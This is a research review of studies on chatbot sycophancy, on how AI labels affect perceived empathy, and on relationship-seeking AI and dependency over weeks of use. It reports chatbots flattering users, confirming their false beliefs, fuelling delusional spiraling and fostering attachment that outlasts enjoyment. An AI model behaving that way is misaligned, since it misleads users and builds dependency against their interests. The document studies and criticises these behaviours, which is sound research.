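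A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. At least some people can evidently recognise the difference when they can compare chatbots, but most of them don't choose one for its objectivity. This makes it less likely that flattery succeeds only because people fail to detect it.

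### Noticing flattery and believing it anyway

People notice flattery when it is crude enough. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users' experiences, users recognised sycophancy partly by the flattering words. Some then changed the chatbot's instructions, some learned to ignore the compliments, and others switched to a different AI.

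A chatbot can agree with a user without flattering words, so people who look only for those words can miss the agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts a user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position or the person. It cites evidence that language models produce the two through separable internal mechanisms. A company that responded to complaints by removing the compliments could therefore leave the agreement in place and make it harder to detect.

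Sycophancy may sometimes involve no flattering wording for people to notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as the choice of examples that fit what the user already believes. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply only confirming examples. Of the people who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who used the ordinary chatbot. Even if every example from such a chatbot is accurate and free of praise, the user may become more confident in a wrong answer.

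People don't always discount sycophancy when they recognise it. Fogg and Nass's players enjoyed praise that they knew was random. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reviews several studies in which some people became more sceptical when they detected sycophancy, while others accepted it or even liked it. One of them described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The paper also discusses Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who spiralled into false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

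Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen even to a careful reasoner. Suppose the woman who lost the job thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel was biased. She also gives even odds that her chatbot is an honest judge, correct 80% of the time, or a yes-man that always agrees. She should then expect it to agree with her 90% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong. If it does agree, the chance that the panel was biased rises to:

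(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If the chatbot is a yes-man, she has become ten percentage points surer for no good reason, even though she allowed for that possibility. She should gradually realize it is a yes-man as it keeps agreeing with her on unrelated questions, but only if she keeps track, and she may already have sent the angry email by then.

As a more practical test, she could start a new conversation, describe the interview as a member of the panel might, and ask whether the panel had been fair. If the chatbot supports the panel as readily as it supported her, its agreement was worth little. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that this test would sometimes expose even an ordinary chatbot, since the version with no special instructions cleared both sides in about a quarter of conflicts.

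## Does support lose its value when people know it comes from an AI?

The woman who lost the job might value a chatbot's reply less than the same words from a person, even if the reply is warm, accurate and free of flattery. Seitz's comparison of a chatbot with a physician suggested this, but it relied on separate samples and stock phrases. Researchers also can't simply compare a chatbot's reply with a friend's, because one may be better written.

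Studies can separate the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the reader thinks wrote it by varying the two independently. Two writers and two labels give four combinations, two of which have a false label. Comparing the writers shows whose replies work better, while comparing the labels shows how much people's response depends on who they believe wrote the reply (the label effect).

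### Feeling heard

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested all four combinations of actual and stated source in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024). People recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives, then received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or a stranger whom the researchers had asked to make them feel understood. The researchers kept the replies similar in length and told each person, truthfully or not, that the reply came from Bing Chat or from a human.

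*실험 & 통계 분석 실습* (roughly, "Experiments and statistical analysis practice"), a Korean course page, reanalyses the answers of 455 participants. Each average below combines either both labels or both writers.

| Rating (1 to 7) | AI wrote it | Human wrote it | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
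| Feeling that the responder understood | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies did better than human replies on every measure, but the AI label lowered every score. The label reduced feeling heard about as much for human replies as for Bing Chat's (p = 0.94 for the difference). Even a reply that a person had written, and may well have meant, made readers feel less heard when they thought an AI had written it.

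Outside experiments, labels are usually true. To estimate how an honest AI compares with an honest stranger, one can add the gain from the AI's better writing to the loss from its label. For feeling heard, this gives:

0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

That is close to a tie, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also notes. By the same calculation, the AI is 0.37 points ahead on accuracy and 0.29 points behind on connection. The label therefore hurt people's sense of connection with the responder most and their opinion of the text least.

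An AI reply that matches a stranger's may not match a friend's. Bing Chat concentrated on emotional support, while the human writers more often gave practical suggestions or described their own experiences. Bing Chat told someone torn between repairing an old truck and buying a new one that the choice was hard, but a friend who knew the truck might have offered better support.

### The same words under two labels

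In the nine studies of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues gave 6,282 people replies written by AI and varied only whether they were labeled as human or AI. When people thought a human had written the replies, they found them more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

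Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first of these studies as a class project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025). Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and then read a reply labeled as coming from either an AI or another participant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the replies. Among the 272 people in the final analysis, the human label raised perceived empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study. Replies with the AI label still averaged more than 8 out of 10.

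This first study had no group that read the reply without a label, so part of the effect may be that the human label raised people's opinion of the reply, not that the AI label lowered it. A stranger who writes a fluent, caring and relevant paragraph in a minute is impressive, but people may expect that from a chatbot.

The label also affects whom people turn to for support. Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they would wait days for a person's reply even when a chatbot's was available immediately. Effective AI replies do little good if people in distress never ask for them.

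### Closeness to an invented student

Kleinert and colleagues studied a longer exchange. For about 15 minutes, 492 students took turns answering questions with a partner, using the Fast Friends procedure. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model, answering as students it had invented. Participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

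When everyone believed the partner was human, the AI's answers created more closeness than human answers did on personal topics such as a most treasured memory (4.48 against 3.85). In small talk, the human answers scored higher, but the difference was not significant. The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because confiding is risky, and that an AI does not face this risk.

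For personal topics, calling the partner an AI reduced average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. The paper's title states that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for "only" is weak. Going by the published averages, the AI's lead over humans fell from 0.63 points to less than 0.1 when people thought they were talking to an AI. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.155), and Yin, Jia and Wakslak found no sign of a similar pattern in a larger sample.

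The AI label seems to have lowered people's initial closeness to their partner more than it slowed the growth of closeness, although the researchers did not test these two effects separately. Before the personal questions, when participants knew little more than their partner's name, age, home and subject of study, closeness was already nearly 0.3 points lower with a supposed AI. From then on, it rose by about 1.0 point with a supposed AI and 1.2 points with a supposed human.

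The AI label also made the partner's answers implausible, because software has no treasured memory of student life. People may have felt less close partly because they were reading an obviously invented biography. The label might have reduced closeness less if the chatbot's answers had not described a personal past.

### When a person may have had help

AI now helps write many messages. A friend might ask a chatbot to improve a note to the woman who lost the job, and she might guess that the friend had help. Hohenstein and colleagues studied a simple version of this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023). According to a presentation from the MIT Media Lab, 219 pairs discussed an issue with "smart replies" (short suggested messages that the user can send with a tap) available to both partners, one or neither.

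Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual*, reports that actual and suspected use of an AI tool in conversation had opposite effects. People who used the tool wrote more positively, and partners thought better of each other. But people thought worse of a partner they suspected of using it.

The harm from suspecting that a partner used AI is less certain than the benefit from using it, because the researchers controlled who had smart replies but not who suspected their partner of using them. Someone who found a partner cold might have suspected AI for that reason.

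Rubin and colleagues similarly found that participants who were told a human had written to them saw the reply as less empathic if they suspected that an AI had helped. Zhao's replication, which had a smaller sample, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.28). Zhao wonders whether people now mind less when others use AI, as long as the message still comes from a person.

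In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people read advice that researchers had labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with AI, so participants did not have to guess whether AI was involved. They rated advice credited to a human as more empathic and more reliable than advice with either of the other labels, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings did not differ detectably between the AI label and the mixed label.

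### Why the label might matter

People may value support from an AI less because they think a machine feels nothing, which is in line with mind perception theory. Rubin and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care produced most of the effect. In Zhao's study, the label significantly changed how much people thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them, but not how well they thought it understood them (p = 0.078). The smaller effect on accuracy in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment also fits this explanation.

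AI's lack of feeling can't fully explain why support loses value, though. The friend who improves a note with AI may still be sorry, and a doctor who consults an AI can still care about a patient. If only feeling mattered, both should keep most of their credit. The AI label also made medical advice seem less reliable, which suggests that some people doubt AI's competence as well as its sympathy.

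Another explanation is that the AI gives up nothing to help. This better explains why people get less credit for their support when they use AI, because tapping a suggested reply takes less effort than writing one. Perry would expect this, having argued that people learn where they stand with someone when that person's empathy takes effort.

However, people don't always think an AI's replies took less effort. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine events such as a father's death and choose between accurately labeled replies from a human and an AI. In the first three studies, people chose the human 57 to 62% of the time. But when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher than the human ones and thought more effort had gone into them.

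Perhaps people judged effort by how detailed and careful the text looked. The second study also suggests that effort does more to make people feel heard when it comes from a person. For each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale, ratings of feeling heard rose by 1.09 points when the writer was human and 0.72 when it was an AI. This is only a correlation, but it shows how effort could matter even if people think the AI put in plenty of it.

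The AI also had fairly easy competition in the first two studies, where research assistants wrote the human replies. In the third, Wenger and colleagues used human replies selected for quality, some from trained crisis responders, and the AI's lead on feeling heard shrank from 0.84 points to 0.21. If the label effect is fairly constant, whether an openly labelled AI beats a person may depend mostly on how well that person writes supportive replies.

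A third possibility is that people doubt the motive behind the message. They may think a company made its chatbot kind to keep them talking, or that an organisation uses one to save money. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, one volunteer worried that people who got a bot while others got a person would feel they weren't "good enough to speak to a person". On this view, the AI label hurts because it implies that the organisation doesn't value its callers enough, and people who chose a chatbot themselves might not feel that harm.

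None of these experiments tests motive separately. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same reply, labelled as AI, and telling some that a charity runs the AI and others that its owner earns money for every minute they spend chatting. To separate feeling from effort, researchers could show participants a caring reply and tell some that a person spent an hour writing it and others that a person pasted it in seconds.

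Evidence from political persuasion doesn't fit the simpler explanation that people dislike AI in general. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated as when credited to a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. People may care less about who wrote an argument than about who comforts them, because they can judge an argument for themselves.

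### Warming to a known machine

Some recent evidence seems to show that disclosure hardly matters. An article in UX Magazine draws this conclusion from experiments in which people knew they were talking to software and still got on with it. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, reports the experiments. In the third, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire and then chatted with two chatbots, one that imitated their personality and one that imitated its opposite. Sixty-four percent felt closer to the chatbot that resembled them, and the average difference was over half a standard deviation.

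The experiment shows that people who know they are talking to an AI still respond to its personality. It can't show that the AI label makes no difference, because everyone was given the same label. People might have liked both chatbots more if they had thought they were talking to a human.

The instructions may also have weakened the label's effect. Castiello and colleagues asked people to judge whether they would get along with the AI "if it were a real person", which encourages them to set aside their knowledge that it isn't one. UX Magazine discloses that OneReach.ai, whose platform ran the experiments, partly funded the research and that one of the researchers advises the company.

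*10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger counter-evidence because it did vary the label. In this experiment, 307 people read a potential partner's answers on a dating profile, all written by a language model. Calling the author human or AI made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest, but how good and how human the answers seemed did matter. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Rubin and colleagues' first study, but only a little over a 50% chance of detecting one as small as Kleinert and colleagues'. The result therefore counts against a large label effect in this setting, but not against a small one.

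For some people, knowing that no human is there is an advantage. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died said he opened up more to ChatGPT because he "didn't feel I was being a burden". The lack of effort that Perry sees as a drawback is a benefit here, because people needn't feel guilty for taking up someone else's time.

People can react in opposite ways to much the same kind of reply. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a stress-management chatbot found "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another thought the message was kind even though they knew it was automated. An average label effect of a third of a standard deviation may therefore include both people who lose most of the benefit and people who lose none of it.

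The label effect might shrink as people become more familiar with chatbots, and Wakslak, quoted by Labroots (2024), acknowledged that the effects may change. There is little sign of this so far. Zhao's replication in late 2025, after chatbots had become much more common, found an effect at least as large as the original. But Zhao's participants were considerably older, so the comparison is a poor test of change over time. The interactions in Rubin and colleagues' research were also brief, as Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* points out. A better test would follow the same people through months of use and measure the effect at intervals.

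### Rules on disclosure

The label effect matters in practice because some laws require the label. As passed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break.

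The experiments suggest that adults who are misled into thinking an AI is human may feel somewhat less heard or less close once they learn the truth, by perhaps a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. But the comfort they lose depended on a false belief, and Kleinert and colleagues warn that the same closeness could help someone steal their data or money.

Most companion users probably already know they are talking to an AI, as all of Lopez Torres's interviewees did. The experiments compared people who thought they were talking to an AI with people who thought they were talking to a human, so they provide little evidence about how reminders affect users who already know. A reminder every three hours doesn't change what these users believe, but it may make the fact harder to ignore. In a study of only 22 people, described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced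 as human*, participants confided more in a chatbot introduced as human even when they knew it was a chatbot.

The timing of a reminder could matter most for someone in despair. Another crisis-line volunteer feared that texters who knew they had reached a chatbot might conclude that "there's no person in the world who actually cares about them". SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would be easier for such a user to bear if it came with a way to reach a person.

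## How much warmth people want, and for how long

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes. The woman who lost her job might talk to her chatbot every evening until she finds work, and by then she may have grown fond of its sympathy or tired of it. Bickmore and Picard's exercise adviser kept its appeal for a month, but their study compared only two versions of it. Researchers need to test several levels of warmth to learn how much people want, and to keep asking the same people to learn how long they want it.

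Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did both. They studied relationship-seeking, behaviour by which an AI invites a personal bond. It goes beyond warmth and includes humour, a distinct personality, claimed feelings, claims of lived experience, and signs of investment in the user. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot might tell the woman that it is sorry and that it knows how rejection feels.

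### Setting the dose

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer into a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the other less so, while subtracting it did the opposite. The calculation is:

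steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ set how strongly the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, sought a relationship with the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was at its most relationship-seeking. With two more settings, −0.5 and +0.5, the researchers could plot people's reactions against λ as a dose-response curve, which pharmacologists use to find out how much of a drug works best.

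Written instructions such as "be very friendly" give less control than steering. Raising the steering strength λ by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.83 and 0.78 points for equivalent instructions to Claude and GPT-4o. Users can also override instructions more easily. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, the instructed models shifted by about four points, while the steered model hardly changed. In a preliminary test with 297 people, replies at higher λ seemed more relationship-seeking and stayed coherent. However, higher λ also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have been reacting partly to its agreement with them.

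### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the five doses, a subject (emotional and personal matters or debates about UK policy), and a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

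The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, either averaged over the four weeks or measured at the end. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.44 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
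| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more but didn't find them more useful. Kirk and colleagues had deliberately made the comparison models cold, so the gaps would probably be smaller against an ordinary assistant. They left the unsteered model out of these comparisons because users could more easily change its manner.

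Giving the model memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable it seemed, though people saw it as slightly more of a friend when it had memory. When the model had no memory, people rated it 33 out of 100 on average for seeming to remember earlier conversations, but they rated relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones. People can apparently mistake a friendly manner for attention to some extent.

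### Why the strongest dose did worse

The version at +0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, friendliness and demand for future companionship, and the version at +1 scored lower on all four. The researchers tested no doses between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so the most popular dose could be somewhat lower or higher than +0.5.

Kirk and colleagues compare this result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. They suggest that heavy displays of emotion, or claims of lived experience, exceed what people expect of a machine. This would fit Seitz's finding that sympathetic phrases made a health chatbot seem less authentic. But the vector increased warmth, humour, claimed feelings and sycophancy together, so we can't tell from the curve which of them was excessive. If the problem was the claims of lived experience, the woman's chatbot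 could perhaps be much kinder without putting her off, as long as it didn't claim to have been through a job interview.

To see how real products compare, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.28. That is only slightly nearer to +0.5 than to 0, though they describe it as closest to the dose with the greatest impact. The trend may matter more, because scores rose by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale, or roughly 0.4 units of λ. If that continued, the median 2026 model would be past +0.5 and in the range where people start to like a model less. Companies may well have noticed users' complaints and stopped the increase before then, and the researchers scored no models from 2026.

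### How the appeal fades

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points. People were getting used to the friendly manner, which psychologists call habituation. But they were also getting used to the cold one. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the gap therefore narrowed by:

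19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points

Slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like a model that did not try to befriend them. Helpfulness ratings stayed about the same for both kinds of model.

Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. Averaged over the month, the two groups did not differ significantly on engagement, and the personal group rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. Perhaps people with one big worry had heard most of the useful advice by the second week, while those discussing policy could choose a new one every day.

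A company that asked for ratings after one chat would see an 11-point advantage for friendliness, more than two and a half times the advantage that remained after a month. This difference matters because developers use people's ratings of short exchanges to train their models. The relationship-seeking models were still ahead at the end, so ratings from short tests still identify the preferred models here, but they greatly exaggerate how much people will value the difference later.

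Companies might favour a friendly manner even if they knew this. Kirk and colleagues paid people to come back, so those with a cold model had time to get used to it, but a customer who finds a chatbot dull can switch to another before that happens.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Someone may check a phone forty times a day and enjoy it less than when they checked it ten times. In severe cases, such as gambling or drug addiction, people keep wanting something that gives them little pleasure and harms them.

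Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people rated the AI, and wanting mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. By a rough calculation from their estimates, it rose by 2.5 points a week with the most relationship-seeking model and 1.3 with the coldest. People's sense of being understood fell by about 2.2 points a week with the most relationship-seeking model and 1.2 with the coldest.

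The researchers were concerned mainly because people became more reluctant to part with the AI while feeling less understood by it. In a human friendship, excitement often wears off as understanding grows. The researchers also found that people who had used relationship-seeking models were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though this effect didn't appear after a single session.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people knew the conversations were about to end for good. Sadness at the end of a paid, month-long routine isn't quite the same as a growing urge to talk to the AI. Most of the rise also happened regardless of the dose. People felt less understood over time, but those with relationship-seeking models still felt far better understood than the others.

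The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, people could spend a little more time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that people weren't just being polite. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study.

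People said goodbye most often to the moderately relationship-seeking model, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so the two relationship-seeking versions together didn't differ significantly from the two relationship-avoiding ones. Some people may have said goodbye to the coldest model in the hope of a kind word. Of everyone who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

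Over the month, 45% of people came to like and want the AI more, while 18% came to like and want it less. Another 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if emotional conversations are added to the relationship-seeking model.

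These are small shifts in ratings among the general public, not diagnoses of addiction. Wanting to continue also isn't unique to companionship. The 21-day trial compared a companion chatbot with word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

### Whether a month of warmth does people good

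Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models did not significantly change people's emotional or social health over the month compared with relationship-avoiding ones. They based the two health scores on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection, measured before and after the month. The difference between the two kinds of model was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, and 0.04 for social health. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small benefits from the friendlier manner. Larger benefits might have made lasting attachment to a chatbot harmless, or even welcome. Relationship-seeking models did lift people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points more than the others, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

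What people talked about mattered slightly more than how friendly the AI was. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations). The personal group did about as well as people who had only one session, while the policy group seems to have done better. Kirk and colleagues read this as a missed opportunity rather than a harm, but again people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. The published gain from discussing policy (0.09) is also almost at the bottom of its margin of error (0.08 to 0.25), so at least one of those figures is probably wrong.

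A small experiment in Singapore had similar results. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for five evenings and wrote in a journal for another five. They saw technology as more empathetic after the chats, but their self-esteem was higher after journaling.

An AI built to improve well-being may do a little better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app called Flourish among students at several institutions. Compared with the control group, students with the app became less lonely and felt a greater sense of belonging. Both effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units, and only just reached significance.

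Relationship-seeking models also changed what people believed about AI. After a month, people who used them were 11 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious and about 5 points more inclined to say that they really are, although most people still thought they weren't. A single session did not change beliefs about whether AI really is conscious. Seitz's participants found sympathy fake because they thought software feels nothing. If regular use makes people less sure of that, the same sympathy may seem more authentic to them.

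### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) can't show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, although it is often cited as evidence of this. In this trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed the results for 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

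Because people were randomly assigned, some of the results show cause and effect. Voice made people talk for longer, with 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 5.6 for the neutral one, compared with 4.4 for text. By the end, people who had used either voice were also slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the AI than people who had used text, but these differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent talking.

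That adjustment makes the result harder to interpret. If a voice keeps people talking longer, and the extra time makes them lonelier, comparing people who talked for the same time would leave out that harm. It would also compare different sorts of people, since someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen, while someone who talks to an engaging voice for that long is about average.

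The text and voice groups also don't differ neatly in warmth. In text, 47% of ChatGPT's messages contained an empathetic response, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, so comparing the two voices is a better test of warmth. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, notes that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a friendlier manner made little difference to health.

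The findings about heavy use are correlations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably have felt lonelier and chatted more, and the chatting need not have caused the loneliness. The finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users is also a correlation, because nobody was assigned to use ChatGPT heavily.

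On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change might have come from holidays or the season. Dependence was low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

#### The few who use it most

OpenAI studied ordinary use at the same time. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion, such as affection or requests for support, in more than 3 million conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among that mode's 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

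Most conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement, and even among power users, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time. In a survey with 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but few people in either group called it a friend. People chose whether to answer the survey, and those who were already more attached may have been more likely to become heavy users.

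An average can hide effects on the people for whom warmth matters most. If one user in a hundred became seriously dependent, a trial of a thousand people would include about ten of them, and their scores would barely affect the mean. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no effect on health is reassuring about the typical user, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who talks to a companion for hours every night.

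#### A shift in whom people would turn to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same MIT and OpenAI trial, found that what people talked about had an effect. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a person or both to discuss personal issues. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

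The increase came from people who had discussed personal topics (31.6% to 43.2%) or chosen their own (24.9% to 34.4%). The share hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the trial's findings about heavy use. It supports the idea that using an AI for personal matters makes people want to do so again.

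The groups already differed before the trial began, at 31.6% for personal topics and 20.2% for non-personal ones, which weakens the result a little. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, so perhaps more of those who disliked confiding in an AI dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, but that may not fully correct for differences in who stayed.

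Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. But people rated the AI's support above the stranger's only if they had originally wanted an AI. According to an automated rating, the AI was equally empathetic towards those who had wanted it and those who hadn't, so the difference lay in how people received its support.

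### Longer and larger trials in 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants mostly preferred a sycophantic chatbot after short chats, also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood over time, especially by the sycophantic version, even though it remembered nothing between sessions.

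The trials differ in several ways that could explain this. They used different models, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied only how much the AI agreed with people, while Kirk and colleagues varied its whole manner. People may tire of an AI that keeps presenting itself as a friend sooner than they tire of hearing that they are right. This is a guess, because no trial has varied friendship and agreement separately over several weeks.

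People who used the sycophantic chatbot also became a little less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. So the woman might start to find her friends slow to sympathise, even if they hadn't changed.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more than the one-day group's, and they saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break. Mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

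This study includes the comparison with life without AI that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked, but it has little to do with warmth. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help during the break. A neutral chatbot could have the same effect by answering questions that people used to ask each other. Participants also knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), so the small effect on loneliness is uncertain.

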